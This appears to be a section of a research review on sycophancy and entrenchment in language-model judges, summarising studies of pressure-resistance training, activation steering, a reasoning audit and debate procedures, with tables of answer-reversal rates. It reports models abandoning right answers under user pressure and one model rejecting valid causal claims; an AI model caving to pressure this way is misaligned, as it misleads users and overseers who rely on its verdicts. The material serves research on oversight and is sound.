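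### Successors, and why the two rates move together

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, ran a similar comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. Over three turns, a persuader argued for the right answer if the model's first answer was wrong, and for a wrong answer if it was right. The questions came from MMLU-Pro and a set of multiple-choice safety questions. The last column, again calculated from the published rates, gives accuracy after the persuader has argued against every first answer.

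| Questions | Training | First answers right | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers fixed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | None | 37.4% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 63% |
| MMLU-Pro | Resist only | 36.5% | 6.6% | 14.4% | 43% |
| MMLU-Pro | Balanced | 37.5% | 73.5% | 89.4% | 66% |
| Safety | None | 72.0% | 94.2% | 71.7% | 24% |
| Safety | Resist only | 90.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 90% |
| Safety | Balanced | 89.0% | 14.0% | 70.3% | 84% |

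Tan and colleagues reject resist-only training as impractical because the model stops accepting corrections. That model loses 20 points on MMLU-Pro, but it is six points more accurate than the balanced model on the safety questions, because nine in ten first answers there are already right and few need correcting. The balanced model still gives up nearly three-quarters of its right answers on MMLU-Pro.

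In both studies, the messages that should change the model's mind look much like the ones that shouldn't. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, made them different. Models with a right answer heard a user suggest a wrong one without giving a reason, while models with a wrong answer received a reference note with supporting evidence. An ideal model could score perfectly on both, so this is a fairer test of whether changes were warranted. (The two rates can't go into the accuracy formula together, because they describe responses to different messages.)

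Training models to resist pressure often made them ignore evidence too. On a fact-checking dataset, it made Llama 3.1 8B give in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, but also accept corrections from a reference note 53.7 points less often. The same training made that model both firmer and more responsive to evidence on questions about obscure people and things, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. But when Ma and colleagues trained four models to resist pressure and accept evidence at once, at least one of the two failed to improve in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3 8B did worst. It gave in only 17% of the time before training, but joint training made it give in more often on three of the four datasets.

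*Resist and Update* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A model fine-tuned only to resist pressure resisted every new wording of it in 125 tests, but updated in only 1% of the cases where it should have.

The trade-off may arise partly because the two behaviours rely on some of the same mechanisms. Shapira and colleagues found a small set of weights in open models that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general ability, but they also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. Similarly, when prompts warned frontier models against deferring to users, the prompts that reduced deference more also reduced updating on credible sources more (a correlation of 0.87).

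Lee tried changing the activations of Qwen3-4B directly. The strongest setting cut dropped right answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%, so accuracy stayed the same. Lee then applied the change only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, although the classifier ranked a right answer above a wrong one 81% of the time. With perfect knowledge of which answers were right, the gain was 6.9 points. The classifier's ability to recognise right answers therefore limited the gain, and a judge has the same problem.

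That experiment made the model answer without reasoning, and the link between the two failures may be weaker when the model can reason. Lee trained a classifier to predict which wrong answers a model would correct, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. The classifier predicted this better than the model's own confidence did when replies were cut short, but not when the model could finish them.

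*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to separate the two failures without training. The model first quotes the parts of a message that are pressure and the parts that are information. The method then lowers the model's attention to the pressure and raises its attention to the information. When a user's claim and a note in the prompt supported different answers, the method reduced how often Qwen3.5-9B followed the user from 22.5% to 5.5% and increased how often it followed the note from 44.0% to 58.2%. But the notes were deliberately false, and the test counted following them as success, so it would give full marks to a judge that believed a debater's forged document. Another limitation is that debaters usually put pressure and evidence in the same sentences.

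The choice of test also matters for the last of these methods. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that its models accepted 64.8–79.6% of valid corrections. In each correction, the user only proposed the right answer and added "I am not sure". Accepting such a hesitant claim is sometimes reasonable, but a high acceptance rate doesn't show that the models could recognise a good argument.

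### Auditing an answer against its own reasoning

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) starts from cases where a model's verdict contradicts its reasoning. A model may explain that a drug appears deadly only because doctors give it to the sickest patients, then label the claim that the drug kills people "valid". An auditor can notice the contradiction without knowing the right answer.

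Chang's auditor is another model call, and it passes a response only if

- the response contains all the required parts;
- those parts don't contradict one another;
- the verdict follows from the reasoning;
- and, when a user has applied pressure, the verdict doesn't rest only on the user's opinion.

If the response fails, the model tries again with the auditor's criticism in its prompt and an instruction to be highly sceptical and ignore all user hints. After repeated failures, the model must follow a stricter format, listing its variables and assumptions and stating what evidence would change its verdict. After five retries, the system returns the best attempt.

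The first of the two errors tested was excessive scepticism, meaning the rejection of valid causal claims. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted only 40% of the valid claims in the simplest category, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted all of them. In one case, Haiku denied that striking a match had caused it to light, on the grounds that oxygen was also necessary. Excessive scepticism differs from entrenchment because the model has no earlier verdict to cling to.

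The second problem was instability. On 304 cases about interventions, the researcher told each model that its answer might be inaccurate and asked it to rethink, whether or not the answer was right.

| Model | Right verdicts dropped | Wrong verdicts fixed | Accuracy before and after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.7% | 100% | 61.8 → 87.2 | +25.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.7% | 64.9% | 87.8 → 84.5 | −3.3 |
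| GPT-4 Turbo | 37.9% | 33.3% | 98.0 → 61.5 | −36.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 75.8% | 5.4% | 81.6 → 20.7 | −60.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.2% | 100% | 96.7 → 27.3 | −69.4 |

Sonnet's perfect correction rate is based on only about ten mistakes. Asking models to rethink caused the reversals that Chang calls a sycophancy trap, but most models hardly changed their verdicts when a user openly argued for the flawed claim.

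These rates all come from models without the audit. Chang reports its effect only on a third set of 100 counterfactual cases, where GPT-5.2 had answered "conditional" 92% of the time instead of committing to a verdict. With the audit, models hedged less and became better at accepting valid claims and rejecting invalid ones, but the paper plots these gains without giving numbers. It also doesn't separate the audit's effect from that of the sceptical prompt or the extra attempts. We therefore don't know whether the audit reduces either capitulation or entrenchment under challenge.

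The audit can't correct a judge that reasons consistently from a false belief, since such a judge passes every check. It may help with capitulation when the written reasoning still supports the original verdict, as the reasoning did in about half of the cases that Li and colleagues studied with reasoning models. It could do harm when a model corrects a mistake but leaves the error in its written reasoning, because the auditor would then reject a right answer. An instruction to ignore hints would also be wrong for a debate judge, whose job is to listen to the debaters. The audit needed an average of 1.8 retries per case for frontier models, or more than five model calls instead of one.

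### Changing the procedure instead of the judge

None of these methods has yet been shown to work on judges of AI debate. Changes to the procedure are easier to try because they don't require access to the judge's weights, and researchers have tested some in debates.

Hiding the judge's first verdict corrects only one of the two failures. The evidence comes from advice experiments, where hiding Gemma's first answer reduced its attachment to that answer but left it far too responsive to opposing advice. In Ni's results for Qwen3.5-27B, when the other participant gave an argument, leaving out the model's earlier work raised the share of wrong answers corrected by 23.6 points and the share of right answers lost by 19.7 points. At those rates, it would help only a judge whose first verdicts were right less than 55% of the time. Hiding the verdict adds no computation, but it discards reasoning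 that may have been sound. An experimenter who only wants to measure the judge's prior verdict can avoid this tradeoff by asking for it in a separate session, which takes one extra call.

Attributing the verdict to another model would leave the reasoning in the judge's context. This removed the bias when Gemma was shown only a single letter, but made no difference in Ni's experiment, where the model was shown a full solution. Nobody seems to have tried it on a debate judge. It requires the developer to misstate who wrote the verdict, and the judge may then weigh it as a second opinion.

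AI debate already presents both sides together, and the comparisons with consultancy test this on real debate judges. Debate protected people's right verdicts well, but made Claude Sonnet 4 with installed beliefs less likely to change its verdict in either direction. Those comparisons also add a second debater, so the evidence that layout alone matters still comes from Kim and Khashabi's question-answering experiment. Debate requires a second debater's arguments and, because many judges favour one speaking position, a second run with the order reversed. Balanced training may reduce the need for that second run. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired the 70B and 8B Llama models in discussion, changing who went first made a difference equal to 82% of the gap between their solo scores, compared with 18% when the 70B model had balanced training.

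The evidence from debate for requiring judges to check specific claims is encouraging but indirect. In Elasky and colleagues' study, the judges that benefited from debate nearly always checked the critic's claims, but the researchers did not assign some judges to check and others not to. The weakened judge in the DeepMind training experiment accepted invented quotations, which a simple text search would have caught with very little computation. Checking a mathematical step or running code takes more time and computation, and many disputed questions of value have nothing comparable to check.

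Carro and colleagues tested independent votes on debate judges by having panel members give verdicts before they talked. These votes preserved correct verdicts that panels of identical models later lost in discussion, though discussion helped panels of seven different judges. A panel of seven needs seven verdicts for each debate, and if its members share a false belief, the extra votes only repeat it. Collecting votes before judges see one another's answers is also important. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had to collect first answers separately because a model that saw its partner's answer generally adopted it, even when it would have answered differently alone.
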